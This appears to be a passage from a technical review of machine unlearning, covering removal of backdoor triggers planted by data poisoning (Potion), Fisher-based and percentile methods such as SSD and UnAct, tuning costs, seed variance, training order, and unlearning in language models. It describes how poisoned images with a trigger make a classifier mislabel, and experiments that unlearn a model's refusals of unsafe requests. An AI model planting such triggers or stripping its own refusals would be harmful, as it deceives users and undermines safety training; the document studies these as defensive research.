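The adaptive rule requires the size of the forget set, which is unknown in data poisoning. An attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and gives them a false label, so that the trained model gives that label to any image with the trigger. The owner may find only some of the poisoned images. Retraining without those images doesn't solve the problem, because the model learns the trigger again from the rest.

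*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) replaces the formula's fixed answer with a search. The search starts with a very small edit and measures accuracy on the known poisoned images, using the attacker's labels. If accuracy is still above a fraction ρ of its original value, the search makes the assumed share of poisoned data 10% larger and tries again. The importance scores are computed only once, so each extra step adds little computation. On CIFAR-10, a full search took about 11 seconds, compared with 141 seconds for retraining.

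The formulas printed in *Potion* repeat the inverted ratio, and its pseudocode leaves ρ out of the stopping test. As printed, the search also starts at the known share of poisoned data multiplied by a buffer of 25, which would make the first edit large. But according to the text, the start is cautious and a smaller buffer would save time. Both remarks make sense only if the search divides by 25. It would then take about 34 increases of 10% to get back to the known share, which fits the reported average of more than 30 steps.

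Schoepf and colleagues set ρ to 20% because some poisoned images actually belong to the attacker's chosen class, about one in ten in CIFAR-10. A model that has unlearned the trigger should still give those images that label. If ρ is below 10%, the search has to damage the model enough that it mislabels them, and if ρ is 50% or more, the search stops before the model has unlearned the trigger.

They also changed the label-free score to use the unsquared norm of the outputs. The gradient of ‖f‖² is 2‖f‖ times the gradient of ‖f‖, so squaring gives extra weight to examples with large outputs. The table shows averages over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images known. "Healed" is the share of images with the trigger that the model classifies correctly, relative to a model retrained without any poison.

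| Method | Healed | Change in accuracy | Healed, one known image | Change in accuracy, one known image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 18.24% | 0 | 18.24% | 0 |
| Retrained without known poison | 40.68% | +0.04 | 19.49% | +0.11 |
| SSD, grid of α and λ | 83.41% | −5.68 | 18.24% | 0 |
| SSD, new search | 87.52% | −3.76 | 18.24% | 0 |
| Label-free score, new search | 92.49% | −2.62 | 60.60% | −5.94 |
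| Unsquared norm, new search | 93.72% | −1.41 | 68.01% | −1.34 |

The search did better than a grid of 50 combinations of α and λ, with α ranging from 0.1 to a million. Settings in the grid scored higher whenever accuracy on the known poison fell further, even when only damage to the model could explain the fall. The same search settings also worked on a vision transformer with a smaller set of photographs. There, the version with the unsquared norm healed 97.28% for the original trigger and 80.78% for a faint wave pattern spread over the whole image.

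This is good evidence that ρ is easier to set than α for poisoning, where the owner can estimate the right accuracy from the number of classes. For a privacy request, the right accuracy may be 0% or 91%, and the search would stop at 20% of the original accuracy either way.

*FiCABU* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a design for unlearning on small devices, stops in a similar way. It applies SSD one layer at a time from the output backwards and stops when accuracy on the forget set falls to random guessing. It also raises the threshold in early layers, which tend to hold general features. A multiplier on α and λ rises from 1 at the output to 10 at the input, so an α of 10 becomes 100 in the first layer. If the forget set is 1% of the data, no exact ratio can exceed 100, so the first layer should not change.

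On CIFAR-20 subclasses other than rockets and mushrooms, stopping early cut ResNet-18's computation by 87.5% and raised accuracy on the retained data to 93.07%, from 92.28% with SSD. The depth multiplier alone gave 92.58%, and the original network had 96.95%. The user still has to supply the original α, the maximum multiplier and the accuracy at which to stop.

Cho and colleagues set that accuracy at 5% for CIFAR-20 and included only classes on which SSD already reached it. A retrained ResNet-18 would recognise about 11% of the rockets and 80% of the babies. On faces, the method used about a hundred-thousandth of SSD's computation, which suggests that it edited only the output layer. If so, the rest of the network would still hold everything it had learned about the forgotten face. Low accuracy cannot rule this out. Muizz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on ResNet-18's final features,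 and it could still identify the forgotten class almost perfectly after every unlearning method they tested.

### Fixing the size of the edit

UnAct, an alternative to SSD by Muizz and colleagues, also uses a percentile, but keeps it the same regardless of how many forgotten images the owner supplies. For ResNet-18, UnAct ranks the channels of the last block by how strongly they respond to those images, weakens the weights into and out of the top few per cent, and repeats the process for up to 20 rounds. Using a percentile limits the damage that a noisy score can do, whereas SSD's threshold does not limit how many weights change.

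UnAct was tested on forgetting whole classes from the three CIFAR datasets, using anywhere from one image to all the images of the class. In 125 runs, ResNet-18's accuracy on the retained classes was never more than 2.45 points below the retrained model's. With five images of a CIFAR-10 class, the gap to the retrained model was 0.21 points, compared with 67 for label-free SSD and 90 for SSD.

UnAct has three settings of its own: the percentile, the strength of each cut and the number of rounds. Muizz and colleagues chose them from 100 combinations by comparing the results with retrained models. Accuracy also fell with repeated unlearning requests. After UnAct removed five CIFAR-20 classes, accuracy on the remaining ones was 70.1%, compared with 85.7% with SSD.

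The two percentile rules handle small forget sets differently. Given five CIFAR-10 images, adaptive SSD would change about 0.01% of the weights, compared with 2.40% for the whole class, because its formula assumes the model should forget only those five images. UnAct makes an edit of the same size whether it is given five images or the whole class, because it assumes the images are a sample of a class the model should forget entirely. The same five images could come with either request, so the owner still has to know whether the model should forget only those images or the whole class before choosing a rule.

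## Choosing settings and judging them across training runs

To judge whether a setting works, a model's owner has to know how the model would behave if it were retrained without the deleted data, but unlearning is meant to avoid that retraining. Researchers can tune settings against a retrained model because they need one for comparison anyway. An owner who retrained to tune the settings could use the retrained model instead of unlearning.

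In the large benchmark *Deep Unlearn*, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) compared 18 unlearning methods for image classifiers. They chose the settings by running 300 trials for each combination of method, network and dataset. They penalised a trial for any gap between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on retained, forgotten and validation images, and for the success of a membership inference attack. Only the attack part of the penalty could be computed without a retrained model, so choosing the settings required the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid.

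### What a search costs

In the original tests of Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) on CIFAR-20, one SSD run took about 121 seconds and retraining took about 453. At that rate, the 50 trials of Foster and colleagues' search would take about 6,050 seconds, more than 13 times as long as retraining. Scoring the trials also requires a retrained model, which brings the total to about 6,500 seconds.

This figure is an upper bound. The importance scores don't depend on α or λ, so a search can store the scores for the full data and compute those for the forget set only once. In the CIFAR-100 runs, loading the model and computing the metrics took about 110 of the 120 seconds. If CIFAR-20 is similar and a search pays this overhead only once, 50 trials would take about 660 seconds. The actual time lies between these two figures, because each trial needs at least a quick accuracy check.

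An owner can also reuse the settings for later requests. Each one then saves 453 − 121 = 332 seconds, so after 20 requests the savings make up for the time spent on even the longest version of the search, provided the settings still work.

The time needed to try different settings also depends heavily on the code and the evaluation. Lanyon and colleagues report that training a ResNet-18 took about 970 seconds on average, while unlearning with the published SSD code took 12 seconds. At that speed, 50 trials would take 600 seconds, less than one retraining. But they allow another 180 seconds to evaluate each model, which would raise the total to 9,600 seconds (2 hours 40 minutes). With their corrected code, a single run took 373 seconds including evaluation, so 50 trials would take more than five hours.

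Searching for settings can take just as long with other methods. In the benchmark by Cadet and colleagues, fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on the retained CIFAR-100 images was about five times as fast as retraining. If every trial ran at that speed, 300 trials would take as long as 58 retrainings.

### Tuning without retraining for every request

The owner can avoid the circularity by tuning on a stand-in. This means retraining once without some class that nobody has asked to delete, finding settings that match the result, and using them for real requests. Foster and colleagues did this with rockets and a class of vehicles. The real request may differ from the stand-in, however, as it did when their settings ruined the network when applied to the class "baby". Muizz and colleagues had more success after tuning on five classes, but only for other whole classes of the same dataset.

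A fair test of this approach keeps the tuning data separate from the final evaluation data. In *Learning with Unlearning*, Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026) did this for continual learning, in which a network learns a series of tasks without losing earlier ones, by choosing settings on half of the classes and applying them unchanged to the other half. For their unlearning experiments, however, they chose settings on validation data, with a limit on how far the model's usefulness could fall below a retrained model's.

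A smaller grid reduces tuning time, but not by enough to make tuning on each request worthwhile. At 121 seconds per trial, four trials take longer than retraining on CIFAR-20. A small grid may also miss the best values. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried four learning rates for each of eight unlearning methods on each of two language models that accept images as well as text. In 12 of the 16 searches, the selected rate was at the edge of the grid, so a rate outside the grid might have worked better.

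The remaining option is a proxy score that needs no retrained model. Chew and colleagues subtract the average score on the forget set from the average score on the retain set, and choose the settings with the largest difference. This is practical for large models, which few people could retrain, but it favors settings that make the model forget as much as possible.

On the baby subclass of CIFAR-20, for example, SSD left ResNet-18 with 79.25% accuracy on the retained data and 8.85% on the baby pictures, a difference of 70.4 points. The retrained model scored 81.45% and 80.03%, a difference of 1.4 points. SSD's network would therefore score much better on the proxy than the retrained model, even though it had forgotten far too much.

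If the forget set is chosen at random, an owner can use the original model's accuracy on held-out data to estimate how accurate a retrained model would be on the forget set. In one test by Cadet and colleagues, the forget set was a random 10% of the CIFAR-100 training images. The retrained ResNet-18 correctly classified 55% of both the forgotten images and the test images. The original model correctly classified 56% of the test images, so the owner could have estimated the 55% without retraining. This works because, for a retrained model, a random forget set is like any other unseen data. It could fail if the people who ask for deletion have unusual records.

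An unlearned model can come close to the retrained model's average accuracy and still differ from it on individual examples. Vahedifar and colleagues compared two methods for removing individual CIFAR-100 images from a small convolutional network. The network correctly classified 74.9% of the forgotten images after a method called SalUn and 95.6% after their own method, compared with 69.5% for the retrained model. They then used an attack that examines each image separately and tries to tell the unlearned model from the retrained one. It scored 89.45 against SalUn and 55.1 against their method, where 50 means chance, so tuning by accuracy would have favoured the model that was easier to tell from the retrained one.

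In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluations should separate two things that such scores often combine: whether an attacker can tell a forgotten example from one that was never in the training data, and whether the unlearned model treats the forgotten example as a retrained model would. They also test examples that are especially vulnerable to attack, because averages over random examples can hide the worst leaks.

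An attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks was tested after unlearning based on gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set. It identified at least 20% of the targeted images while wrongly flagging 1% of images never used for training. Guessing with the same rate of false flags would identify 1%.

Such an attack takes too much computation to use as a routine proxy, since an owner with enough computing power to run it could retrain the model instead. The attacker first trains shadow models, which are similar networks trained with and without the examples in question, and applies the same unlearning method to them. For a comparable attack, Cadet and colleagues trained networks on 64 different splits of the data and produced 640 unlearned models for each method.

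### One method, 75 trained networks

Reusing settings also assumes that they will suit the next trained model. Lanyon and colleagues tested this with SSD, its label-free version and three other methods. They trained ResNet-18 from random weights 75 times, each with a different seed for the random choices made in training. They then ran unlearning on each network ten times, each with a different seed for any random choices made in unlearning. The forget sets were five whole classes from CIFAR-100, five from CIFAR-20 and five CIFAR-20 subclasses. They kept the settings for each method and dataset the same across all 75 networks.

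The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy for whole classes, in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the average variance across classes. "Between networks" is the spread caused by the training seed, and "between reruns" is the spread from repeating the method on the same network.

| Method | Forgotten class, between networks | Forgotten class, between reruns | Retained classes, between networks | Retained classes, between reruns |
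|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, published code | 0.3 | 0.2 | 11.0 | 6.4 |
| SSD, corrected code | 21.3 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 |
| Label-free SSD, published code | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| Label-free SSD, corrected code | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| UNSIR | 6.2 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Random labels | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Bad Teacher trains the network to imitate an untrained one on the forget set. UNSIR first damages the network with noise and then repairs it. Both methods, and fine-tuning with random labels, also train on retained data, which probably explains why their accuracy on the retained classes hardly varied from one network to another. SSD has no such repair step, and its accuracy on those classes varied by about ten points.

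The corrected SSD code gives zero spread between reruns because it makes no random choices. With the same network, forget set and settings, it calculates the same scores and shrinks the same weights. Running it ten times on one network therefore gives no information about what would happen to a network trained with another seed. The published code's scores depend on which images happen to share a batch, and its accuracy on the retained classes varied by 6.4 points between reruns, the largest such spread in the table.

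Lanyon and colleagues express this as a formula for the variance of an average result. With I trained networks and J unlearning runs on each, it is

(σₜ² + σᵤ²/J) / I

Here σₜ² is the variance between networks and σᵤ² is the variance between reruns on the same network. More reruns reduce only the second term. For UNSIR's accuracy on the forgotten class, for example, these variances are 38.6 and 22.9. Ten runs on a single network give a standard error of 6.4 points, while one run on each of ten networks gives 2.5. For a deterministic method, σᵤ² is zero, so extra reruns don't reduce the standard error.

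Repeating the unlearning on the same network helps for some randomized methods. When the forget set was a subclass, results from fine-tuning with random labels varied more between reruns (6.6 points) than between networks (2.7 points). Since training a network usually takes much longer than unlearning, a researcher with a fixed budget may do best with a few unlearning runs on each network. The recommended number of runs per network averaged between one and five for each method.

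SSD's results varied much more between networks for some classes than for others. With the published code, the variance in retained accuracy between networks averaged 120 across the classes, with a standard deviation of 195. The usable range of α differs between classes, and α = 10 was probably near the edge of that range for the unstable ones. A small difference between two trained networks could then determine whether SSD shrinks many weights that the retained classes need.

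Lanyon and colleagues report that the corrected code made results more stable across training seeds and closer to those from retraining. That holds for accuracy on the retained data, but the spread in accuracy on the forgotten class rose from 0.3 points to 21.3. Correct scores produce lower ratios for many weights, so the old threshold of 10 probably failed to remove the class from some networks. The wider spread is therefore stronger evidence against that threshold than against the correction.

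Estimating average accuracy precisely would take an impractical number of trained networks. Estimating retained accuracy with the published SSD code to within one point, with 95% confidence, would take 494 networks on average. Estimating forget accuracy with the corrected code to the same precision would take 1,749. These figures assume normally distributed errors, which is a poor assumption for accuracies near zero.

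The failure rate is also more useful to an owner than the average accuracy. If a method works perfectly on nine networks in ten and ruins the tenth, the average describes none of them. The owner has one trained model and needs to know the chance that the method will ruin it. Counting the failures among the 75 networks would estimate that chance directly, and would require far fewer networks than calculating a precise average.

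Lanyon and colleagues found similar variation outside image classification. They trained five copies of a small Llama language model and tried to make each one forget facts about fictitious authors. After gradient ascent, the results ranged from good forgetting to almost none.

### When the order of training matters

The order of a model's training stages, like the random seed, can affect unlearning. Developers often train language models in stages, for example on general instructions, then on mathematics, then on refusing unsafe requests. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, ask whether unlearning can match retraining if it ignores the order of these stages. Their argument covers what they call local methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set.

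A model with a single weight shows the difficulty. Suppose the weight starts at 0, stage A moves it halfway from its current value to 2, and stage B moves it halfway from its current value to 10. Training on A and then B takes the weight to 1 and then 5.5, while training on B and then A takes it to 5 and then 3.5. If the owner wants the model to forget B, the weight should be 1 in both cases, because that is where training on A alone would end.

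We can now apply gradient ascent to B's squared error, with a step size that increases the weight's distance from 10 by 10% at each step. The model at 5.5 comes closest to the right answer after seven steps and the model at 3.5 after three, so no single number of steps suits both. Each step also widens the gap between the two models by 10%.

Yu and colleagues prove the general result for linear regression with more weights than examples. The difference between two models trained in opposite orders has a component in the directions used by the forget set. Gradient ascent multiplies this component at every step, so the models' predictions eventually diverge exponentially, and at least one model must eventually be far from any single retrained target. The proof does not rule out a good match after a few steps, so the researchers tested that case experimentally.

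The researchers trained five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 billion to 14 billion weights, on the same four datasets in sequence: instructions, facts about fictitious authors, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They placed the refusals first, second, third or last and kept the other three datasets in the same order, so retraining without the refusals would follow the same sequence in every case. They then used gradient ascent or one of two gentler variants to make each model forget the refusals.

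The order in which a model had learned the data had a large effect on unlearning. After one epoch of gradient ascent, the average log-probability of refusals in the 8-billion-weight Llama model fell by 14.9 if it had learned them first and by 2.9 if it had learned them last. The most recently learned data was the slowest to be forgotten in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. Yu and colleagues count only one exception, but their results table contains two. In the larger models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

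The order of training also affected what the model forgot. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a Llama model on two differently worded unsafe answers and a refusal for each of 40 prompts, then made it forget one of the unsafe wordings. Only that wording became less likely in four of the six training orders, while both unsafe wordings did in the other two.

The theorem does not apply directly to the main methods based on the Fisher matrix or the tangent kernel, because they use extra information that can remove the dependence on order. Fisher forgetting uses the retain set's curvature, tangent-kernel scrubbing uses the retained examples, and SSD uses stored scores for all the data. In the one-weight example, the retain loss consists of A's pull towards 2 and an equal pull towards the starting value of 0. A Newton step on that loss takes both models to 1, the correct answer.

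The Newton step requires knowing where training started and how strongly each stage held the weights near their previous values. It also fails in directions where the retain loss is flat. Shrinking weights does even less to remove the effects of training order. If SSD multiplied both weights by 0.2, the results would be 1.1 and 0.7, which still differ.

Stability is therefore a stronger assumption for models trained in stages. Fixing the random seed is not enough, because removing data from an early stage changes the starting point of every later one. The assumption is safer when the forget set comes from the last stage, since the earlier stages stay the same. Tangent-kernel scrubbing fits this case best, because it treats the weights before fine-tuning as the known starting point. Yu and colleagues do not measure how far apart training runs with and without the forget set end up, so their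 results don't show how often stability fails in practice.

### Is the problem peculiar to Fisher methods?

Other unlearning methods are also sensitive to settings and training runs, but Fisher forgetting did worst in the broadest comparison, by Cadet and colleagues. They tested nine combinations of five image datasets and two networks, ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer. For each combination, they started from ten networks with different initial weights. They included Fisher forgetting and influence unlearning, but not SSD or tangent-kernel scrubbing. Influence unlearning uses a Fisher-based approximation to estimate the change in weights.

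A method failed in a combination if it did not produce a usable model from every one of the ten networks. Fisher forgetting failed in all nine combinations, and influence unlearning failed in six. Gradient ascent and three other methods failed in one to four combinations, and twelve others never failed. Plain fine-tuning on the retain set did surprisingly well once tuned, and tied for first place at matching the retrained model's accuracy.

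This is stronger evidence against Fisher forgetting than most earlier tests, because no settings worked in 300 trials, even with access to a retrained model. It is still not conclusive, because the search may not have included noise scales small enough to leave the networks usable. The forget sets were also random, the case in which Golatkar and colleagues' original results were weakest.

Even with good settings, results for the same method varied with the initial weights, as did results for the retrained models. On CIFAR-100, the attack correctly picked out 10% of the forgotten images in all ten retrained ResNet-18 networks. None of these networks had trained on those images, but some images look like training data with almost any network.

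Changing a setting can also reverse the ranking of two methods. Chew and colleagues compared nine unlearning methods for image-and-text models, none of which uses the Fisher matrix or the tangent kernel. One of them, KL Min, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for changing the model's answers on retained data. Another, RMU, pushes the model's internal responses to the forget set towards a random direction. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU was clearly better and KL Min seemed to have no effect. At 0.00005, KL Min was better by a wide margin. A benchmark that used the same learning rate for every method could therefore favour either one, depending on the rate.

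A third method, which trains the model to answer that it doesn't know, worked at only one of four learning rates in a test on pictures of fruit. At the other three, accuracy on the forget set had hardly changed after eight epochs. A method that appears ineffective in a published comparison may therefore have been run with the wrong settings. This may have happened in some of the independent tests of Fisher forgetting.

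The method that Vahedifar and colleagues propose shows that newer Fisher methods are still sensitive to their settings. It calculates diagonal Fisher scores for both the retained and the forgotten data, resets the weights that matter mainly to the forgotten data, and then repairs the network on a sample of retained images. An earlier version shrank contested weights whose ratio of scores exceeded a threshold, much as SSD does. The researchers abandoned that rule because the results depended strongly on the threshold, which had to be retuned for each dataset.

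The current version uses percentiles instead, but it still needs a setting for how much more a weight must matter to one side than to the other. With this factor set to 1, so that any difference was enough, ResNet-18's accuracy on the retained CIFAR-10 classes fell from 92.9% to an average of 52.5%, with a standard deviation of 33 points across three seeds.

The size of the retained sample also affected forgetting. With the default 10% of the retained images, the network forgot the class completely. With 5%, it still recognised 46.3% of the forgotten class on average, with a standard deviation of 40 points across the three seeds. With 1%, it recognised 6.5%. Less data did not consistently make forgetting worse, so an owner with a smaller sample could not use the published result to predict their own.

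## Fisher-based unlearning in language and multimodal models

A request to make a language model forget usually concerns a fact, a text, a person or a dangerous skill, and often nobody knows which training documents the model learned it from. The retain set is then only a sample of text on which the model should keep working. Retraining from scratch is impractical, so researchers pursue one of two aims, which McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, call approximate retraining and output suppression. For approximate retraining, researchers repeat only the last fine-tuning stage without the forget set and compare the unlearned model with the result. For output suppression, they check that the model stops giving the unwanted answers and otherwise changes little.

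The TOFU benchmark measures how closely unlearning approximates retraining. It contains 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, and a model fine-tuned on all of them has to forget 1%, 5% or 10%. The WMDP benchmark tests output suppression with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

Most recent methods keep only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. Some use it to divide a gradient, others to scale an already known weight change or to choose which weights to leave unchanged.

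### AIM: dividing the update by the Fisher score

*AIM* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) removes knowledge of particular people from models that answer questions about images. It first learns a pattern of pixel changes that, when added to any picture of those people, makes the model answer that it doesn't know who they are. It then trains the image encoder to give the original pictures the same features as the altered ones. The language model stays fixed, so it can still answer text-only questions about those people.

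Fisher scores limit the damage to other people's pictures. With g for the gradient of the forgetting loss, each step is

d = −η (F_full − F_f)⁻¹ g

F_full contains the scores for all the data, saved at the end of fine-tuning, and F_f is the forget set's share. Fisher forgetting uses the same shortcut, which means the method needs no retained images when a request arrives. It also needs no labels, because the scores measure how far the image features move when a weight changes.

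Lee and colleagues use Hutchinson's method to estimate the diagonal without storing the matrix. The method multiplies the matrix by a vector of random signs, multiplies the result entry by entry by the same signs, and averages over many draws. AIM runs 100 iterations. For a 2×2 matrix with 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, the signs (1, 1) give (3, 3) and the signs (1, −1) give (1, 1), which average to the correct diagonal, (2, 2).

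The method then adds damping equal to the mean score m, and sets η to m × 10⁻⁵. If m is the mean before damping, a weight with score F has a learning rate of

10⁻⁵ × m/(F + m)

A weight with a score of zero gets a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which is ordinary for fine-tuning. An average score halves this rate, and a score 99 times the average divides it by 100. The division can therefore only reduce a weight's learning rate, so it never causes the huge updates that small curvatures cause in a Newton step. Multiplying every score by the same number also changes nothing, so it no longer matters whether the software sums or averages over examples. However, weights with low scores get almost the same learning rate, whether their score is a tenth or a thousandth of the average.

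The table shows the percentage of questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open image-and-text model, answered correctly after forgetting 10% of the people in the ReMem benchmark.

| Method | Uses retained data | Forgotten people | Forgotten people, new pictures and wording | Retained people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | | 91.7 | 94.0 | 100.0 |
| Gradient ascent | No | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| AIM | No | 38.3 | 35.1 | 78.8 |
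| Gradient ascent plus training on retained data | Yes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.6 |
| MANU (removes neurons) | Yes | 20.0 | 25.6 | 98.4 |

AIM avoided the collapse that gradient ascent caused, but two methods with access to retained data removed more of the targeted information and preserved more of the rest. AIM had a smaller effect on another benchmark, MLLMU-Bench, where the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 57.5% to 49.9% for people to be forgotten and from 55.4% to 51.7% for people to be retained. These comparisons include no model retrained without the people to be forgotten, so the right amount of forgetting is unknown.

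The ablations concentrate on the pixel pattern, and every result comes from one random seed, so it is hard to judge how much the damping and the learning rate matter. The learning rate may matter a lot, since changing it reversed the ranking of two methods in Chew and colleagues' comparison of image-and-text models. The saved scores also become outdated as the encoder changes. The cosine similarity between the retained people's scores before and after unlearning was between 0.67 and 0.79, where 1 would mean that the scores' relative proportions had not changed. Lee and colleagues consider this stable enough, but warn that the approximation may fail with larger steps or longer training.

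### Task arithmetic: a score for each weight

Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, build on a simple method called task arithmetic. It fine-tunes the original pretrained model on the forget set alone, which moves the weights from w₀ to w_f, and then subtracts that movement from the model that has to forget:

w → w − s(w_f − w₀)

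Ordinary task arithmetic sets s to 1 and tends to forget too much, because some of the subtracted weights also serve the retained data. Cai and colleagues give each weight its own factor. With g_f and g_r for the weight's average gradients on the forget and retain sets, it is

s = g_f² / (g_f² + g_r²)

plus a small constant to avoid division by zero. If the gradient is 3 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set, the weight makes 90% of the movement. A variant without the squares gives 75%.

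The squared version averages the gradients before squaring them, so it is not really the Fisher diagonal. The published code for Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) has the same error. Here the error also makes the factor depend on the sizes of the two sets. If gradients cancel at random, the squared average is inversely proportional to the number of examples. With 40 forgotten and 3,960 retained answers, a weight that matters equally to both sets would then get a factor of 0.99 instead of 0.5. Real gradients don't cancel so completely, but the error still favours forgetting, especially when the forget set is small.

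The next table shows results for unlearning 10% of TOFU from a Llama model with 1 billion weights. Forget quality is the logarithm of the p-value from a test for differences between the unlearned and retrained models' answers, so 0 is best. Extraction strength measures how much of an answer the model can complete when given the answer's opening words.

| Method | Forget quality | Extraction, forgotten | Extraction, retained | General usefulness |
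|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | −21.4 | 0.706 | 0.737 | 0.599 |
| Retrained | 0 | 0.059 | 0.746 | 0.591 |
| NPO with retained data | −4.5 | 0.093 | 0.151 | 0.423 |
| Task arithmetic, s = 1 | −12.5 | 0.046 | 0.114 | 0.451 |
| Task arithmetic, s = 0.5 | −2.8 | 0.082 | 0.309 | 0.548 |
| Factor from plain gradients | −1.1 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.542 |
| Factor from squared gradients | −1.7 | 0.077 | 0.295 | 0.548 |

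NPO (negative preference optimisation) trains the model to disfavour the forgotten answers. Both versions with individual factors did better than NPO and ordinary task arithmetic, but so did halving the movement of every weight. Halving accounts for most of the improvement, and it preserved slightly more of the retained answers than either gradient-based factor. The individual factors come closer to the retrained model on forget quality, without a search for the best constant. Cai and colleagues found the results highly sensitive to that constant. However, no method in the table kept half of the retrained model's extraction strength on the retained answers.

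Squaring is only one possible choice of exponent. In a sweep over exponents from 0 to 8, forget quality was best at 0.25 when the model had to forget 1% of the data, at 2 for 5% and at 1 for 10%. With an exponent of 8, the model kept the most answers it was meant to retain but forgot too little. Forget quality is also hard to compare between requests of different sizes because it is based on a p-value, which falls as the number of questions grows. For the same model with no unlearning, forget quality was −2.2 at 1% and −21.4 at 10%.

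The method needs gradients from the retain set, but using a fifth of the samples gave similar results. A complete run at 10% took 7 minutes, compared with 23 minutes for NPO. On MUSE, a benchmark of news articles, the squared version scored 0.464 for knowledge of retained articles, compared with 0.560 for the retrained model and 0.023 for ordinary task arithmetic.

### Choosing which weights to edit so that forgetting survives compression

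Many owners compress a language model before release by quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a few levels (16 in the common NF4 format). If unlearning moves a weight by much less than the gap between levels, rounding usually sends it back to its old level and the knowledge can return. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found that a range of existing unlearning methods produced weight changes 47 to 828 times smaller than the smallest gap.

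They explain this with a bound based on the diagonal Fisher. Suppose the owner accepts a rise of ε in the retain loss and changes n weights by equal amounts. If F̄ is the average Fisher score of those weights, each can move by at most

√(2ε / (nF̄))

With ε = 0.02 and F̄ = 1, each weight of a Llama model can move by at most 0.0000022 if all 8 billion move at once. The smallest gap is about 0.00084, and only about 57,000 weights could move that far at once.

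The usual form of such a bound divides by the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue, which is zero when the Hessian has no inverse. Sadhu and colleagues use the diagonal because its average stays positive. Their method, MANSU, doesn't invert the Fisher matrix either. It works in three steps:

1. Use 50 forgotten examples to find the ten layers that contribute most to the unwanted answers, and freeze the rest of the model.
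2. Train those layers to forget, but set a weight's gradient to zero if its retain-set Fisher score is above the 99th percentile. A penalty also keeps the model's predictions on retained text close to the original ones.
3. After training, enlarge every change that is smaller than the smallest gap until it equals that gap.

The second step approximates a projection onto directions in which the retain loss is flat, but a diagonal matrix cannot represent most of those directions. In the earlier example with two weights that must add up to 4, the retain loss does not change if one weight rises by as much as the other falls. Both weights have the same Fisher score, so a mask must either freeze them both or let them move independently.

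The third step doesn't guarantee a new level, because the gaps between levels differ in size. If the levels were 0, 1 and 4, a weight at 4 could move by the smallest gap, to 3, and still round to 4.

On WMDP's biology questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 4 points lower after quantisation, so quantisation strengthened the forgetting. With gradient-based methods, accuracy recovered by about 3 to 7 points. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed within 3 points of the original, although Sadhu and colleagues define successful retention as a loss of at most 2 points.

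This modest damage also casts doubt on the bound. MANSU edits about 3.2% of the weights, and by the same formula, moving that many weights by the smallest gap should raise the retain loss by about 91. Either the edited weights have much lower scores than the assumed average, or the quadratic approximation fails.

In one sensitivity test, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the selected layers with a random selection of the same size. At a similar level of forgetting, their measure of change in the parts of the network responsible for the answers fell from 1.143 to 0.743. The result supports choosing the layers carefully but doesn't test the Fisher threshold.

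### Reusing the optimiser's squared gradients

Fisher scores are awkward to compute for large models because standard software often has to process the examples one at a time. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li and colleagues propose reusing numbers that training has already produced. Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, keeps a running average for every weight:

v → βv + (1 − β)ḡ²

where ḡ is the average gradient over a batch. They tested v as a substitute for the diagonal empirical Fisher, which uses the dataset's own labels, in five applications: merging models, pruning weights, training only a few weights, measuring the similarity of tasks, and learning new tasks without losing old ones. Across six experiments, it performed about as well as the Fisher diagonal and better than methods that used neither. Unlearning was not one of the applications.

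In unlearning, v could replace the full-data scores that SSD and AIM require. If the owner has kept the optimiser's state, this needs no extra computation and no training data. However, v is again based on the square of an averaged gradient. If gradients cancel at random in batches of 32, v is 32 times too small and every SSD ratio is 32 times too large. Li and colleagues correct for this by multiplying v by the batch size. The correction is unnecessary in model merging, where a common factor cancels, but in SSD it would change which weights pass the threshold.

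The running average also gives more weight to recent gradients. At Adam's usual β of 0.999, a gradient's weight falls to 37% of its initial value after 1,000 steps (the paper gives about 10,000). If a model was trained in stages, v would mostly reflect the last stage.

### Is the diagonal better than simpler methods?

The clearest comparison comes from McKinney and colleagues, who changed only the matrix and kept the rest of the method the same. Their method, K-FADE, raises the loss on the forget set while changing predictions on the retain set as little as possible:

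d = αG⁻¹g / √(gᵀG⁻¹g)

G is the Fisher matrix on the retain set, with labels sampled from the model's predictions. The denominator makes the predicted divergence on retained text α²/2 for a given step size α, regardless of the damping.

K-FADE approximates the Fisher matrix with K-FAC, which keeps interactions between weights. For each layer, K-FAC stores one matrix describing how the layer's inputs vary together and another for the gradients at its outputs, and it treats the inputs and gradients as independent. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Its full Fisher matrix would have a trillion entries, whereas K-FAC stores two million.

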